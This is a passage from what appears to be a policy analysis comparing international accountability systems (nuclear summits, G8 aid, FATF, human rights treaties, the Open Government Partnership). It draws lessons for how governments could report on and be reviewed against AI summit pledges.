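The second of these could apply even to a report that nobody outside government reads. When companies filled in the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire on AI, their departments similarly had to agree on who was responsible for what.

The evidence is limited because torture happens in secret, and a country that begins to investigate it properly may record more cases than before. A new government may also both write better reports and treat prisoners better, in which case the reports did not cause the improvement. Following the same country over many years helps to account for long-standing differences between countries, but it cannot fully solve this problem. Shadow reports are also of little use where the government imprisons the people who would write them.

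### The Open Government Partnership

The Open Government Partnership, which eight governments founded in 2011, comes closest to the reporting structure that several writers want for AI. Each member writes a national action plan with civil society groups. The plan usually runs for two years and covers matters such as public contracts or access to information. The partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism then appoints researchers to assess every commitment in the plan.

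These reviewers judge compliance and effectiveness separately. They assess how far the government completed a commitment and whether the commitment made government more open. They have generally found that governments complete most of their commitments fully or substantially, but that far fewer commitments lead to major change. The Toronto scores for G7 and G20 promises cover only compliance.

Some open government plans already deal with AI. New Zealand's plan for 2018–2020 included work on how government agencies use algorithms, and in July 2020 the government published a voluntary charter in which agencies promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions. France's plan for the same years included a commitment on the transparency of public algorithms. These commitments had a responsible office, a set period and an independent reviewer without requiring a new AI body. However, they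 concerned the governments' own use of software, and a commitment on testing advanced models would fit poorly in an open government plan.

The partnership can declare a member inactive, as it did with Azerbaijan in 2016 over restrictions on civil society. This sanction matters only to a government that wants to remain a member, and Hungary withdrew later that year while the partnership was examining a similar complaint.

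### What the five systems have in common

| System | How precise is the promise? | Who reviews it? | What does failure cost? | Who can use the result at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear summits | Often a specific national action | No official reviewer; outside groups kept count | Embarrassment at the next summit | Few people, as much of the subject is secret |
| G8 aid | An amount and a year, but no price basis | G8 governments, with OECD data | Bad publicity | Aid charities and the press |
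| FATF | Detailed common standards | Specialists, mostly from other governments | Public listing, and perhaps costlier finance | Banks and finance ministries |
| Human rights treaties | Broad duties that a committee makes more specific | Independent experts | Public criticism | Campaigners, journalists, parliaments and courts |
| Open Government Partnership | Dated actions of varying precision | Independent researchers | Possible loss of active membership | Groups that helped to write the plan |

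Making a promise precise did not ensure that governments kept it. The Gleneagles promise was among the most precise that leaders have made at a summit, and donors missed it by about two-fifths in real terms. The OECD could calculate the shortfall because the promise was precise, but governments could still report a near success because one phrase was missing. The treaty against torture is worded much more broadly, but campaigners can base specific demands on the committee's recommendations.

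Independent review seems to matter more when somebody can act on it. FATF's assessors would probably have less influence if no minister feared having their country listed, and the Committee against Torture would have less if no parliament or newspaper took up its findings. The nuclear summits had no official reviewer, yet governments kept most of their 2010 pledges. They had chosen those pledges themselves, and their leaders expected to meet again within two years.

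The five systems differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of any single feature. But they suggest that a report is unlikely to change a government's conduct merely by existing.

### Which of these conditions AI initiatives have

Like the nuclear summits, the AI summits bring leaders together, ask for voluntary action, and give governments a reason to have something to report at each new meeting. Outside groups are also willing to track whether commitments are met, as the Midas Project did with companies' safety frameworks. The OECD already gathers information on national AI policies, much as it did on aid.

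The AI summits mostly lack house gifts, the national commitments that leaders brought to the nuclear summits. The AI declarations are full of things that governments hope to do together, which brings back the problem of many hands. The Swiss hosts could ask each leader to bring one national action to Geneva, with a date, and would need no one else's consent to do so. They should exclude anything a government has already finished, to avoid the nuclear summits' most obvious mistake.

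Counting the results of AI pledges would be harder than in nuclear security, where a kilogram of uranium is the same in Ukraine and Chile and an inspector can confirm its removal. Aid is less uniform, but donors had agreed on what counts as aid long before Gleneagles. Governments have not agreed on what counts as AI spending, as the dispute between the European Commission and its auditors showed, or on what counts as training an official. They could start with pledges that need little definition, such as opening a laboratory or publishing a set of test results.

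AI initiatives also lack assessors with FATF's access. The Council of Europe's convention will rely on a conference of governments, and UNESCO has no independent body to check members' reports. The nearest equivalent may be the staff of the AI institutes, who understand the subject and already meet. However, they test models, not governments, and would probably resist a task that made their colleagues abroad less willing to share information.

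A penalty like the one Morse describes would be even harder to arrange in AI. Morse argues that listing works on countries that compete for capital. The closest equivalent in AI is access to advanced chips. Belfield proposes threatening to cut off that access, but the threat would put the least pressure on the countries that control the supply. The nuclear security summits had the same weakness because they left out military material, which only a few powerful states possess.

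The human rights route needs no such leverage over other countries. It relies on parliaments, courts, a press and campaign groups that follow AI closely, which many democracies already have. These groups seldom get a regular report on what their government promised abroad, or an occasion when a minister must respond to it. The Council of Europe's conference could provide both if it held public hearings and accepted shadow reports. This route offers much less in countries where nobody can safely criticise the government.

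The nuclear experience also suggests that the question of permanence should not be left until the end. In 2014, 35 countries signed a joint pledge, known as a gift basket, to follow IAEA guidance and accept peer reviews. They then registered it with the agency so that other countries could join and the text would last after the summits ended. Ten years later, Roth listed it among the commitments that had faded. An AI pledge would need an organisation instructed to ask about it each year, as well as one to store it.

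### Who joins, and what they would have done anyway

High completion rates are weak evidence that a system works if governments join only when they already meet its demands. The Open Government Partnership partly requires this, since countries must meet a minimum standard of openness before joining. Leaders attended the nuclear summits by invitation, and each chose what to promise.

The summits urged governments to ratify a treaty amendment extending the rules on protecting nuclear material. By mid-2018, 47 of the 53 summit countries (89%) had joined it, as had 69 other countries, about half of the world's remaining states, according to figures from Kutchesfahani and colleagues. Simply comparing these two rates can be misleading.

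The summits may have caused part of that gap. Of the participants, 18 had ratified before the first summit and 26 more did so over the next six years, some after pledging to. But the organisers had invited many countries because they had nuclear material or power stations, which also gave them more reason to join the treaty than a state with neither. It would be fairer to compare summit countries with non-participants that have similar nuclear programmes, if enough exist.

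This problem affects FATF less because it can list countries that didn't volunteer for review. But its choices aren't random, since listed countries have the weakest laws and so the most room to improve. Other countries may change their laws to avoid being listed, and a study that compares listed countries with unlisted ones would miss that part of the lists' effect. Human rights treaties attract both governments that already respect rights and governments that sign with little intention of doing so, so it is hard to predict whether comparing signatories with other countries would overstate or understate the treaties' effect.

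If the Geneva summit offers a voluntary annex on reporting, the first signatories will probably be governments with good records and well-staffed ministries. Their reports could show 90% completion and still reveal almost nothing about what the annex would do for other governments. The hosts could learn more by drawing lots to decide which half of the signatories report in the first year and which half in the second. With 30 governments the comparison would be rough, but the first to report would not have selected themselves.
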